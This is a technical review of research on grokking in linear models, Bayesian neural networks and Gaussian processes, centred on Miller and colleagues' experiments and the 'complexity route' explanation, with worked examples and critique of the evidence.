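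A more recent linear classifier produces a delay without any adjustable tolerance. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives each example a label of 1 or −1, one input equal to the label times a small number s, and d inputs of pure noise. The model's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, so accuracy is the ordinary share of correct answers. The weight on the useful input is the product of two trainable numbers and grows slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model fits many of the training labels through chance correlations with the noise inputs, which raises training accuracy but doesn't help on new examples. Learning the useful input takes a time of order 1/(s(1 − r)) when there is no weight decay and r is below 1.

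Near r = 1, a further delay occurs for the same reason as in Levi and colleagues' model. The smallest eigenvalues of the noise inputs approach zero, so leftover weights on the noise keep test accuracy low even after the model has learned the useful input. With 400 examples and 395 noise inputs, the model still reached 95 per cent test accuracy without weight decay. When the useful input was very weak, a λ of only 0.00001 was enough to keep the model from reaching that accuracy. In this model, the late rise in accuracy does accompany a change in what the classifier relies on, from chance patterns in the noise to the input that determines the label.

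## Linear regression and Bayesian neural networks with useless inputs, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Levi and colleagues produced a long delay before generalisation in linear regression with random inputs and no penalty on the weights. The same month, Miller and colleagues reported grokking in a very different linear model, with two training examples, four features of which only one is needed, and a penalty that turned out to be essential. They also added useless inputs to the data of neural networks, and the more they added, the longer the networks took to generalise. The 2024 version of their paper, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, added several checks on the linear model that changed which conclusions the experiment can support.

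### Two training points and four features

The task is to tell whether a number x is positive. Miller and colleagues draw x from a standard normal distribution and give the model a target of 0.3x. The model predicts a weighted sum of x, x², x³ and sin(100x), and the prediction counts as correct if it has the same sign as x.

Weights of 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 reproduce the target exactly, so the last three features are unnecessary. Two of them are also misleading, because x² is positive for both classes and sin(100x) changes sign each time x changes by about 0.03. The third, x³, always has the same sign as x, so a model that used it alone would classify every input correctly.

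The loss is the mean squared error divided by a constant for the noise variance, plus twice the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the complexity in this experiment. Training starts with a weight of 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each of the other features. Miller and colleagues call this start unusual and say they needed it for a clear demonstration.

They trained the model five times on different random data. Between about epoch 20 and epoch 1,000, accuracy on unseen data was well below training accuracy, but by about epoch 2,000 the two were close. Each run had two training points, so its training accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and 100 per cent means only that both signs are right.

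An example with two training inputs, 1 and −1, shows what happens during the delay. Without a penalty, gradient descent takes the weights from their starting values to about −0.06, 0, 0.84 and 0.93. These weights fit both targets exactly, but the sine feature determines the answer for most inputs between −1 and 1, and the model is right on only about 70 per cent of new inputs. Two examples determine only two combinations of the four weights, so gradient descent leaves the other two at their starting values. A weak penalty slowly shrinks those two, and the weights end near 0.13, 0, 0.13 and −0.07. These fit the targets almost as well and give the right answer for about 88 per cent of new inputs.

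The dimension ratio r is 2 here, but weight decay helps more than it did in Levi and colleagues' model when r was above 1, because three of the four true weights are zero.

### Removing the penalty and changing the start

When Miller and colleagues removed the penalty, the model did not grok within 1,000,000 epochs. More training would not have helped, because the training error cannot correct the unseen directions. This result weakens a claim in the first version of the paper that grokking in non-neural models is evidence that it is not specific to stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from a sample of the training data) or to penalties on the weight norm. Their linear model used both and could not grok without the penalty, so only their Gaussian processes supported the claim. The abstract of the 2024 version omits the claim.

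In another check, they started the weight on x at α and each of the other three at 1 − α. The grokking gap shrank as α rose and was about zero at α = 1. They also compared the model when it did well on the training data with the model when it did well on unseen data. They expected long gaps to go with a large change in complexity, and short gaps with learning driven mainly by the error, and they report that the results matched.

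The check is less informative than it looks. At α = 1 the model starts with weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which already give the right sign for every input, so generalization cannot be delayed. Changing α also changes both the size of the starting weights and their distribution over the features. The sum of squared weights is 3 at α = 0 and 1 at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. The last two starting points are therefore equally complex by the experiment's own measure, although only α = 1 classifies every input correctly at the start. Any difference in their gaps must come from how much weight lies on the misleading features, which total complexity does not capture.

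Miller and colleagues also tracked the individual weights. The final weights were similar from every starting point, and the weights on the three extra features shrank slowly, which they describe as the model gradually ignoring distractions. The similar final weights are guaranteed, because squared error plus a penalty on squared weights has a single minimum for any given training set. The curves are averages over five runs, so leftover weights of opposite sign can cancel. In the worked example, x³ ends with as much weight as x.

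### Whether a contrived example counts

Miller and colleagues anticipate the objection that the setup of this experiment is too specific. They answer that grokking does not appear under normal circumstances anyway, so it is unreasonable to demand that it do so here. They accept that one setting cannot establish how widely their proposed mechanism applies.

This is a good answer if the claim is only that linear regression can grok, since one example is enough to show that, but it is a poor defence of the experiment as evidence for the mechanism. Miller and colleagues put nearly all the initial weight on features the model doesn't need, and in half of the directions only a slow penalty can remove that weight. They built the delay into the starting weights, much as Žunkovič and Ilievski built theirs into shifted training sets. The run without the penalty confirms that the construction works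 as intended, but mathematically it could not have turned out differently.

The other objection is that accuracy on unseen data did not always reach 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues reply that a solution can generalise without being perfect, and they show one run that reached 100 per cent. The reply is fair because their definition of grokking allows imperfect accuracy, although a single selected run adds little support.

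The shortfall occurs because the penalty favours a solution less complex than the true rule, even though the account assumes that less complex solutions generalise better. In the worked example, the sum of squared weights is 0.09 for the true rule but only 0.04 for the favoured solution, which fits the training data equally well and gets 12 per cent of new inputs wrong. Reducing complexity does help raise accuracy from 70 to 88 per cent, but with so few examples it doesn't single out the true rule.

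### Complexity as the length of a message

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single number for each weight. Each weight commonly has a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and training adjusts these distributions. A wide spread means that the weight's exact value matters little. To make a prediction, the network can draw several sets of weights and average the resulting outputs.

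Miller and colleagues trained such a network on the sum of two terms. The first is the error, which here is the average cross-entropy over weights drawn from the network's current distribution Q. The second is the complexity, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to a fixed distribution P, called the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln Q(w) − ln P(w) over weights w drawn from Q

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q departs from it. Their prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. If Q is also normal, with mean m and spread s, a single weight contributes

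½(m² + s² − 1) − ln s.

Complexity is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A weight whose distribution still equals the prior adds nothing. One with mean 0 and spread 0.1 adds 2.6 bits, and one with mean 3 and the same spread adds 9.1 bits. Large weights and precise weights therefore both increase complexity.

The bits can be understood as the length of a message. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* argued that networks generalise well when their weights contain much less information than the training answers, and proposed penalising the information in the weights. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the underlying argument to work by Wallace in 1990 and by Hinton and van Camp in 1993.

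In the argument, a sender knows the training answers and a receiver has only the training inputs. They agree in advance on the network, the training procedure and the prior. The sender trains the network, draws one set of weights from Q and transmits it using a code designed for P, which takes about −ln P(w) nats. The sender then transmits corrections wherever the network's predictions are wrong. The receiver can then reconstruct the training answers, repeat the training and work out Q. Drawing the weights required about −ln Q(w) nats of random bits, and the sender could have used another message in their place. The receiver recovers that message, so its length is subtracted from the total. The net length for the weights is on average ln Q(w) − ln P(w), which is the KL divergence. The corrections correspond to the error term, so minimising the sum of the two terms minimises the length of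 the whole message.

This reading is exact if the cross-entropy is a sum over the training examples. If it is an average, the complexity term has more weight than it does in the message. Miller and colleagues do not say which they used.

If the spreads are fixed, only the m²/2 part of the penalty can change, and this is ordinary weight decay on the means. If the spreads are adjustable, the KL divergence treats useless inputs differently from weight decay. A weight of zero has no weight decay penalty, but keeping it reliably at zero requires a small spread, which increases the KL divergence. Leaving the weight at the prior avoids that increase but adds noise to the predictions. A solution that ignores useless inputs therefore does not necessarily have the lowest penalty in the Bayesian network.

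### Three relevant bits among thirty

The Bayesian network had to learn parity, which here is the product of three bits, each −1 or 1. Knowing only one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because flipping a remaining one reverses it. Miller and colleagues added 27 useless inputs to these three. If all 30 are bits, there are about a billion possible combinations, and a network has many ways to fit a training set through chance patterns in the useless inputs.

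They took the idea of hiding a task among useless inputs partly from *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023). Merrill and colleagues trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 examples, each with 40 bits, of which 3 were relevant. Accuracy on new examples stayed at chance after the network had fitted its training data, then rose suddenly to 100 per cent. At the same time, the number of hidden units that controlled the predictions fell to six or eight. The weights of those units grew rapidly around the transition, while the weights of most other units shrank towards zero.

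In the Bayesian experiment, Miller and colleagues varied how widely they scattered the initial means of the weights. A wider scatter starts the network at a higher complexity. They trained the network three times at each setting and measured the grokking gap at 95 per cent accuracy.

On average, the error fell steeply first and the complexity fell afterwards. Validation accuracy passed 95 per cent while complexity was falling fastest. The starts with longer gaps spent more time at low error and high complexity.

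The order of events fits the complexity account, and the measurement is easier to interpret than for the Gaussian process classifiers because the prior stays fixed, so complexity means the same thing throughout training. But the correlation between the length of the grokking gap and the time spent at low error and high complexity is weak support. A network in the gap has low training error by definition, so if its complexity is also still high, time in the gap counts as time in that state. The two durations will then rise together whether or not complexity causes the delay.

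The manipulation doesn't separate complexity from the size of the weights either. Scattering the means more widely makes the initial weights larger, and *Omnigrok* had already shown that larger initial weights can lengthen the delay in ordinary networks. A run without the KL penalty would have tested whether the falling complexity was necessary, but Miller and colleagues report that test only for linear regression and Gaussian processes.

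They concede a different weakness, that their starting points may not represent the whole space of weights, but reply that practitioners typically use such starting points. That makes the result relevant to practice, but it doesn't answer the causal question. The experiment also cannot show that grokking occurs beyond neural networks, because a Bayesian neural network has hidden layers and can learn features like any other neural network.

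### Random bits added to arithmetic

Miller and colleagues then developed a general method for hiding relevant inputs, which they call concealment. They take an existing task and add inputs that carry no information about the answer. In the 2024 version, these inputs are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first version describes them as draws from a normal distribution, but both versions have the same table of correlations, so one description is probably wrong.

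They applied the method to six arithmetic tasks modulo 7: addition, subtraction, division, x·y·x, x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x. Seven inputs represent each number, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the two numbers take up 14 inputs. They used weight decay of 0.01 to train an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, similar to the one Merrill and colleagues used. They added 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 useless inputs and again measured the gap at 95 per cent accuracy.

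The gap grew roughly exponentially with the number of useless inputs. To test for this, Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the gap:

ln(gap) = a × (number of useless inputs) + b

The correlation between the two quantities was 0.92 over all six tasks, so the line accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm. Within individual tasks, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.97. The reported p-values correspond to 15 runs per task, or 90 in total, which would be three runs per task for each number of useless inputs.

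This is good evidence that useless inputs lengthen the gap in these networks, because Miller and colleagues changed the number of inputs directly and the effect appeared in all six tasks. The evidence for an exponential law is weaker, because it is hard to distinguish exponential growth from other rapid growth with five values between 0 and 40, and Miller and colleagues report no comparison with another curve. Each run also lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so the data could not show a gap longer than that. They suggest a link to the way the volume of a region can shrink exponentially as dimensions are added, but call this speculative.

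Miller and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller and larger initial weights. Networks with smaller initial weights took longer to fit the training data, so they divided the gap by that fitting time. This relative gap increased with the number of useless inputs for every weight size, but it increased less when the weights started small. They had predicted this, reasoning that smaller weights start the network in a less complex region. We would also expect smaller gaps from smaller weights under the weight-norm explanation in *Omnigrok*, so the result does not favour one account over the other.

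The dimension ratio r could also explain the effect of concealment. Adding inputs without adding examples raises r, which can lengthen the gap in Levi and colleagues' linear model without any complexity penalty. A longer gap with more useless inputs is therefore not distinctive evidence for the complexity account. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller and colleagues say they believe a single framework can cover the dimension ratio and concealment, but they do not provide one. Concealed arithmetic without weight decay would test the complexity account better, but they do not report such an experiment.

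All of this evidence comes from ordinary neural networks. It extends the range of tasks on which they are known to grok, but it doesn't show that useless inputs have the same effect in other models. The Gaussian process experiments include a concealed parity task, but no comparable series in which only the number of useless inputs changes.

The modulus of 7 also limits the experiment, because it allows only 49 pairs of numbers, or 42 for division, compared with 9,312 questions in the original division experiment. If half of the 49 pairs were used for validation, 95 per cent accuracy would allow one mistake, and the epoch at which a network passed that threshold could depend on a single pair. Miller and colleagues do not give the number of training examples or say whether a pair in the validation set could also appear in the training set with different random bits. If it could, a network might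 reach full validation accuracy by memorising 49 answers and learning to ignore the bits, without learning any arithmetic.

Even when the pairs do not overlap, a table this small leaves little room for the kind of structure that Nanda and colleagues found. Their network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available modulo 113, whereas only three exist modulo 7. Results at this scale may reflect learning to ignore inputs more than learning a rule, and the two need not become harder at the same rate as inputs are added.

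Concealment also makes the late improvement more gradual. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller and colleagues trained an ordinary network on parity with varying numbers of random bits and fitted S-shaped curves to its training and validation accuracy. They measured the gap between the points where the two curves reached 75 per cent, halfway between the 50 per cent expected from guessing and perfect accuracy. As this gap grew relative to the time needed to learn the training data, validation accuracy rose less steeply, both in absolute terms and compared with training accuracy. Heavily concealed tasks therefore fit a definition of grokking based on delay better than one that also requires a sudden jump.

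## Gaussian process classification and regression

Miller and colleagues' case for grokking beyond neural networks rests mainly on Gaussian processes, because their linear model was contrived and their Bayesian networks were still neural networks. They reported grokking in two classification tasks with typical starting values and in one regression task. No earlier paper had demonstrated grokking in a Gaussian process. However, their explanation depends on complexity, and in classification they could not find a measure of complexity that was clearly related to the delay.

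### Probabilities for whole functions

The probabilities that a Gaussian process assigns to functions before it sees any data make up its prior. Under the prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. The kernel gives the covariances, so two inputs with a high kernel value tend to have similar function values. Miller and colleagues used the radial basis function kernel, which can have a separate lengthscale for each input:

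k(x, x′) = α exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

The amplitude α is the prior variance of the function's values, which determines how far they typically lie from zero. The lengthscale ℓⱼ determines how quickly the function can change along input j. When ℓⱼ is very long, differences in input j hardly affect the kernel, so the predictions hardly depend on that input.

In regression, each training target is the function's value plus normal noise with variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, with σ² added to each diagonal entry, and let y be the list of targets. For a new input x*, let k* be the list of its kernel values with the training inputs. The prediction is then a normal distribution with

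mean = k*ᵀK⁻¹y and variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*.

These formulas give the predictions directly once the kernel settings are fixed, without any gradual fitting of weights.

Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, both with target 1, the amplitude is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. With a lengthscale of 3, the similarity between the two inputs is 0.95. The process predicts 0.95 at both training inputs and 0.96 at the new input 0.5, where the variance is 0.05. With a lengthscale close to zero, the similarity is also close to zero. The process still predicts 0.91 at both training inputs, so it has memorised their targets, but at 0.5 it predicts 0 with a variance of 1, as it would without any data.

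### Choosing the kernel settings

The usual way to choose the amplitude, lengthscales and noise variance is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the process gives to the training targets after averaging over all the functions it allows. For n training examples, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½yᵀK⁻¹y − ½log|K| − (n/2)log 2π.

Training a Gaussian process usually means adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to raise the marginal likelihood. Rasmussen (2022), in the Cambridge lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls this a form of model selection because each choice of hyperparameters defines a different model. In regression, any delay in generalising must therefore arise while the search moves from one model to another.

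Equivalently, training minimises the sum of two terms. The data-fit term, ½yᵀK⁻¹y, is small when the targets follow the pattern of similarities in the kernel. The complexity term, ½log|K|, where |K| is the determinant of K, measures how widely the process spreads its probability over possible sets of targets. It depends on the kernel but not on the targets (lecture slides, Introduction to Machine Learning).

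The two-input example shows how the terms trade off. The table also includes a case where the targets have opposite signs.

| Targets | Lengthscale | Data fit | Complexity | Sum | Probability density of the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | near 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.058 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.49 | −0.58 | −0.09 | 0.174 |
| (1, −1) | near 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.058 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 6.49 | −0.58 | 5.91 | 0.0004 |

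With a lengthscale near zero, the process gives both sets of targets the same density. Increasing the lengthscale to 3 makes neighbouring targets more likely to be similar, which triples the density of (1, 1) and reduces that of (1, −1) by a factor of more than 100. The total probability over all possible sets of targets is fixed, so a flexible kernel that can fit many of them gives each a low density. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher with the long lengthscale for (1, 1) and with the short one for (1, −1).

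The same trade-off can suppress useless inputs. In *Sparsity by Default*, Cai (2026) fitted a Gaussian process to 120 examples with two inputs, only one of which affected the output. The lengthscale of the relevant input settled at about 1.7 and that of the useless input at about 140. A finite lengthscale on a useless input adds flexibility without improving the fit, so training lengthens it. The derivative of each kernel value with respect to a lengthscale ℓ contains the factor 1/ℓ³, so the pressure to lengthen it weakens as it grows, and the useless input keeps a very small influence.

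Rasmussen's lecture lists avoiding overfitting among the merits of the marginal likelihood. But this applies to the settings that maximize it, and a gradual search for them may pass through settings that overfit. Cai also warns that the marginal likelihood can have several local maxima, so the result depends on where the search starts.

### A delay with two training points

The example with targets (1, 1) can produce a long delay. Suppose the true answer is 1 everywhere, and gradient descent adjusts the lengthscale with a learning rate of 0.1 while the amplitude and noise variance stay fixed. If the lengthscale starts at 0.2, the predictions at the training inputs are within 0.1 of their targets from the start, but the prediction at 0.5 starts at 0.08 and takes about 290 steps to come within 0.1 of the correct value. If the lengthscale starts at 0.15, the prediction takes about 720,000 steps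 to get that close.

The search is slow because the gradient is proportional to the similarity between the two training inputs, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a lengthscale of 0.15. The training data therefore give the optimizer almost no evidence that the inputs are related until the kernel already assigns them some similarity. Adam would cross this flat region much sooner because it enlarges the updates when gradients are small. The example shows that choosing the kernel can cause a delay, but it can't explain the length of the delay in experiments that used Adam.

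The complexity term contributes almost nothing to this escape. When the similarity c between the inputs is tiny, increasing the lengthscale reduces the data fit term in proportion to c but the complexity term only in proportion to c². Removing the complexity term barely changes how long the prediction at 0.5 takes to become accurate. The search does move from a complex kernel to a simpler one, and the prediction improves late, but mainly because of the data fit term.

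This is possible because the data fit term is not the same as training error. *A Weighted Kernel Method for Approximation that Adapts to Learned Multivariable Structure* (2026) points out that for noise-free data, yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest function that passes through all the targets, where the kernel defines the norm. If the noise variance in the example is zero and the targets are (1, −1), both lengthscales fit the targets exactly, but the data fit term is 1 for the short lengthscale and 18.5 for the long one. We could reasonably call this squared norm a kind of complexity, so the objective divides less cleanly into error and complexity than the names suggest.

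### A sine wave from three starting points

Miller and colleagues used regression to examine how the starting point of the hyperparameter search affects grokking. The target was sin(2x) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they randomly shifted the training inputs to make their spacing uneven. Because the kernel had only two hyperparameters and the marginal likelihood is exact in regression, they could plot the data fit and complexity for every pair of values and trace the path of each search across the plot.

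They compared three starting points:

- Start A had high error and low complexity, and the search could reach settings with low error and low complexity more easily than settings with low error and high complexity.
- Start B had low error and high complexity, and settings with both low error and low complexity were harder to reach.
- Start C already had low error and low complexity.

Only the search from start B showed grokking. The plots showed no clear example of the spherical Goldilocks zone from *Omnigrok*, though that zone concerns weights rather than kernel settings.

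This is the clearest of the Gaussian process experiments. It needs no approximation, the task has no useless inputs, and the model has only two settings, which leaves little room for a hidden mechanism. The model can learn only how fast the function varies and how far it ranges. With one input, it cannot learn which inputs matter, nor can it build a circuit for computing sines. The late improvement is therefore hard to explain with any theory that requires a representation to form inside the model.

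The experiment gives weaker evidence that complexity is the cause. Start B already fits the training data without generalising, so there is a gap from the beginning if the search is slow to leave that state. Start C is already among the settings with low error and low complexity, which leaves little room for a gap. Three starting points can show only that the outcome depends on where the search begins, not how the length of the gap depends on complexity.

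Miller and colleagues don't report sine regression without the complexity term. They write that their experiments demonstrate the need for regularisation in their Gaussian process cases, but they cite only classification runs. In the two-point example, removing the term makes no practical difference to the delay, so it remains open whether the delay in regression depends on it. A test would have to hold the amplitude fixed, because raising the amplitude always reduces ½yᵀK⁻¹y, the data-fit term that would remain.

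### Classifying positive and negative numbers

Classification requires an extra step because the answer is a category and the function's value can be any number. The process converts each function value into the probability of one of the two classes. The average over functions then has no exact formula, so Miller and colleagues used variational inference. This method approximates the distribution of function values given the training data by a normal distribution q and maximises

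the average log probability of the training labels under q − β × KL(q‖p),

where p is the prior that the current kernel settings define. With β = 1, this quantity is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. KL is the divergence that served as the complexity measure for the Bayesian network.

Training now adjusts q as well as the kernel settings. In regression, the predictions can be computed exactly for any kernel settings, but in classification they also depend on how far the fitting of q has progressed. A delay in classification could therefore come partly from fitting q, which is more like fitting a set of weights than adjusting kernel settings is.

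In their simplest classification task, Miller and colleagues drew numbers from a standard normal distribution and labelled negative numbers 0 and positive numbers 1. They trained with Adam and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed both the data and the starting point. Validation accuracy rose late and did not reach 100 per cent, but they judged it high enough to count as grokking.

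Perfect accuracy is hard to reach on this task because the training data only show that the boundary lies somewhere between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, and new numbers can fall in that interval. As in the sine experiment, there is only one input, so the Gaussian process cannot be learning to ignore irrelevant ones. The task is also similar to the one on which the paper's linear model grokked, but the Gaussian process did not need a contrived starting point.

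### Parity among 40 inputs

The other classification task was to predict the parity of three bits, with 37 useless inputs added by concealment. The useless inputs were drawn from a normal distribution, and the experiment again used five seeds. The Gaussian process grokked. During training, the lengthscales of the 37 useless inputs grew while those of the three relevant inputs shrank.

A process with equal lengthscales would do badly here because the useless inputs dominate the distance between examples. If those inputs have variance 1, they add 74 on average to the squared distance between two examples. The three relevant bits add at most 3 if their values are 0 and 1, or 12 if they are −1 and 1. With every lengthscale at 1, the similarity between two typical examples is less than 10⁻¹⁵, even when their relevant bits agree. Each training example is then similar only to itself, so the process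 can fit its training labels but can do little better than guess on a new example.

Raising all the lengthscales together doesn't solve the problem. At a common lengthscale of 6, typical examples become noticeably similar, but changing one of the three bits reverses the answer while reducing the similarity by only about 1%. The process needs long lengthscales on the useless inputs and fairly short ones on the three bits. Then only eight combinations of bits matter, and a modest training set can contain each of them many times. The lengthscales moved in this direction during training.

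Whether this counts as feature learning affects what the experiment can rule out. In a forum post about the first version of the paper, Miller and colleagues wrote that if Gaussian processes cannot learn features, the parity result supports the idea that grokking does not need feature learning. That condition is doubtful here, because the process learns which inputs to use, although it builds no new features from them. *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, a later study of Recursive Feature Machines, describes a related way of adapting a kernel to the task as feature learning and reports that these machines grok too.

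The history of automatic relevance determination, which learns how much each input matters, also makes the distinction between Gaussian processes and neural networks less clear. According to Cai, David MacKay introduced the method for Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. Radford Neal then showed that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, provided that the priors scale suitably. This result allowed researchers to apply the method to Gaussian processes, with a separate lengthscale for each input.

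In the parity experiment, the Gaussian process's lengthscales slowly adapt to parity, turning an unsuitable kernel into a suitable one. This is much like the change that the lazy-to-rich explanation of grokking describes in networks. Miller and colleagues are right that the explanation does not strictly cover Gaussian processes, because it concerns a kernel derived from a network's weights. The tasks with one input are better evidence against explanations based on features, because the kernel has only scale to learn in those tasks.

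### A complexity measure that depends on the prior

In Gaussian process classification, unlike in the Bayesian network, the prior changes whenever the kernel settings do. The KL term can therefore rise or fall because of a change in q, the prior, or both. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the KL term's values at two points in training may not be comparable, and report that they saw no clear relationship between the term and grokking in classification.

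Interpreting complexity as the length of a message fails for the same reason. If the sender tunes the prior to the data, the receiver also needs the new kernel settings, and the KL divergence doesn't count the bits used to send them.

Miller and colleagues identify two specific problems. For one, setting q equal to the prior makes the divergence zero, however flexible the prior is, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the model is simple. The divergence also contains something like a data fit term. They write it for a normal q with mean μ and covariance Σ, which gives

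KL(q‖p) = ½[μᵀK⁻¹μ + trace(K⁻¹Σ) + log|K| − log|Σ| − n],

where K here contains only kernel values, without the noise variance. The term ½log|K| resembles the complexity in regression, but ½μᵀK⁻¹μ resembles the data fit. In regression, where the exact distribution can serve as q, the KL divergence still does not reduce to the complexity term of the marginal likelihood.

In the two-input regression example with a lengthscale of 3, the complexity term of the marginal likelihood, ½log|K|, is −0.58 for both sets of targets, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The KL divergence of the exact distribution from the prior is 1.54 for (1, 1) and 3.35 for (1, −1). With a lengthscale near zero, the KL divergence is 2.32 for both. For (1, −1), the long lengthscale is therefore more complex than the short one by the KL divergence, but simpler by ½log|K|. A researcher could get opposite answers from the two measures about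 whether complexity fell before the process generalised.

They propose two alternatives. One is to use only the entropy of the prior, which is ½log|K| plus a constant. This measures the flexibility of the kernel and ignores q. The other is Laplace's method, which approximates the distribution of function values by a normal distribution centred on the most probable values. Its version of the complexity term is

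½log|B|, with B = I + W^½KW^½,

where I is the identity matrix and W is a diagonal matrix that records how sharply the log probability of each label curves at the most probable function values.

When a logistic function gives the class probabilities, B depends indirectly on the labels. Miller and colleagues argue that it does not, because the label drops out of the formula for the curvature, but the curvature also depends on the most probable function values, which depend on the labels. In the two-input example, treated as classification with a lengthscale of 3, ½log|B| is 0.187 when the labels agree and 0.205 when they differ. The dependence is small, so Laplace's term is still a much better measure of the kernel's flexibility than the KL divergence.

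They trained classifiers by variational inference from three further starting points: a short lengthscale with a high amplitude, a short lengthscale with a small amplitude, and intermediate values of both. They then drew the paths of the kernel settings over plots of Laplace's data fit and complexity. This puts every point of a path on the same scale, which the KL term could not do. But they did not report a measured relation between the new complexity term and the grokking gap. Training also optimised the variational objective, so the plotted quantities differ slightly from those that guided it.

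They also suggest holding either q or the kernel settings constant while training adjusts the other, which could show where the delay arises. If a classifier with fixed kernel settings still generalised late, the choice of kernel could not fully explain the delay. They warn that grokking might disappear under a different approximation unless the task also changed.

### What removing the KL term can prove

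Miller and colleagues also trained the Gaussian processes on both classification tasks without the KL term, and neither grokked. They take this as evidence that these cases need some regularisation and that the complexity route may be necessary in them. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the runs give much less support to the second.

In the objective as written, the kernel settings appear only in the prior, and the prior appears only in the KL term. With β set to zero, the objective rewards q for giving the training labels a high probability but does not favor one lengthscale over another. Some implementations store q at a smaller set of reference inputs and use the kernel to extend it to the training inputs. The kernel settings can then still affect the fit, but they are guided only by the fit to the training labels. Removing the KL term therefore removes the complexity penalty and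 most or all of the pressure to choose a suitable kernel.

Removing the KL term also removes ½μᵀK⁻¹μ, which resembles the data fit. In the two-point regression example, the data fit moves the process from a memorising kernel to a generalising one. Something similar could happen in classification, and a run without any KL term can't separate this effect from that of ½log|K|. Removing or weakening only ½log|K| would be more informative, although the objective might then need other changes to keep the amplitude from growing without limit.

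If a Gaussian process never generalises without the KL term, the term may be necessary for generalisation without explaining why it happens late. Varying the factor β in the objective, much as Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in *Omnigrok*, could show whether the KL term controls the classifiers' delay, but Miller and colleagues report only runs with the term and without it.

### Later references to the Gaussian process results

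No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a later study of grokking in Gaussian processes in the three years since the first version of the paper. Later papers mostly cite the result in passing. Xu and colleagues list it among studies of grokking beyond neural networks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) summarises it as showing that a trade-off between complexity and error drives grokking in these models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence from classification supports.

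Other work uses Gaussian processes to analyse grokking in neural networks. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) starts from the correspondence between very wide networks and Gaussian processes, then follows how the kernels inside two kinds of network adapt to the data. Its results don't test whether a Gaussian process trained on its own also generalises late.

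The regression experiment would be the easiest to repeat because it has only two kernel settings and an exact objective, and Miller and colleagues have published their code. Running it from many more starting points with the amplitude fixed, both with and without the complexity term, would show whether that term affects the length of the gap or whether a slow search for a better lengthscale is enough to explain it.

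## The proposed general account: search guided by error and complexity

Miller and colleagues proposed one explanation, which they call the complexity route to grokking, for the delays in their linear models, Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks. In this account, grokking can occur whenever training minimises the sum of an error and a complexity, because the search may find a complicated solution that fits the data long before it finds a simple one. Later theorems support one part of the account, the slow drift from one well-fitting solution to another. The weaker part is the notion of complexity, which means something different in almost every experiment.

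### The argument

The argument covers models whose training objective has the form

loss = error + complexity.

The account starts by assuming that "solutions with minimal possible complexity will generalise better" on the task. Miller and colleagues consider this justified for tasks such as modular arithmetic, where a short rule generates all the answers, and likely to hold for many others.

Suppose that low-error solutions are easy to reach from a typical starting point if they are complex, but not if they are simple. Training then soon finds a complex solution that fits the training data but does not generalise. If a path leads from there to a simple solution without the loss ever increasing, the complexity penalty slowly moves the search along it. Performance on unseen data improves as the search approaches the simple solution, and this late improvement is grokking.

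The earlier two-weight example follows this route. With λ = 0.01, weight decay shrinks w₂ from 3 to zero, and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The entire decrease comes from the penalty.

The path condition rules out cases where a barrier separates the two kinds of solution, since gradient descent with small steps cannot cross it. The condition doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will take the path, because the steepest direction may lead to a different minimum. It also doesn't guarantee a delay, because a short, steep path would satisfy it too.

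None of these conditions is specific to neural networks. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that grokking should not depend on the type of model and could occur wherever complexity and error guide the search. A type of model that never groks would not contradict this conclusion. For example, a kernel method with a complexity penalty also minimises a sum of error and complexity terms, but if a formula gives the solution directly, there is no gradual search that could be slow.

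### From a general theory to one mechanism

Miller and colleagues made larger claims in the first version of the paper, from October 2023. They called the route their hypothesis of grokking, and sometimes the complexity theory of grokking. They accepted that a general theory should apply in every setting where grokking occurs, and that another setting could prove theirs false. In the abstract, they reported progress towards a more general theory, alongside the claim about stochastic gradient descent and weight norms.

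The April 2024 revision describes the route in the same words but calls it a possible mechanism, and the abstract no longer includes either claim. Miller and colleagues now state that the route is not exclusive, though they believe it could be sufficient in neural networks and may be the dominant mechanism in their non-neural cases. By then they were also discussing work by Kumar and colleagues and by Levi and colleagues, who had found delays without a complexity penalty.

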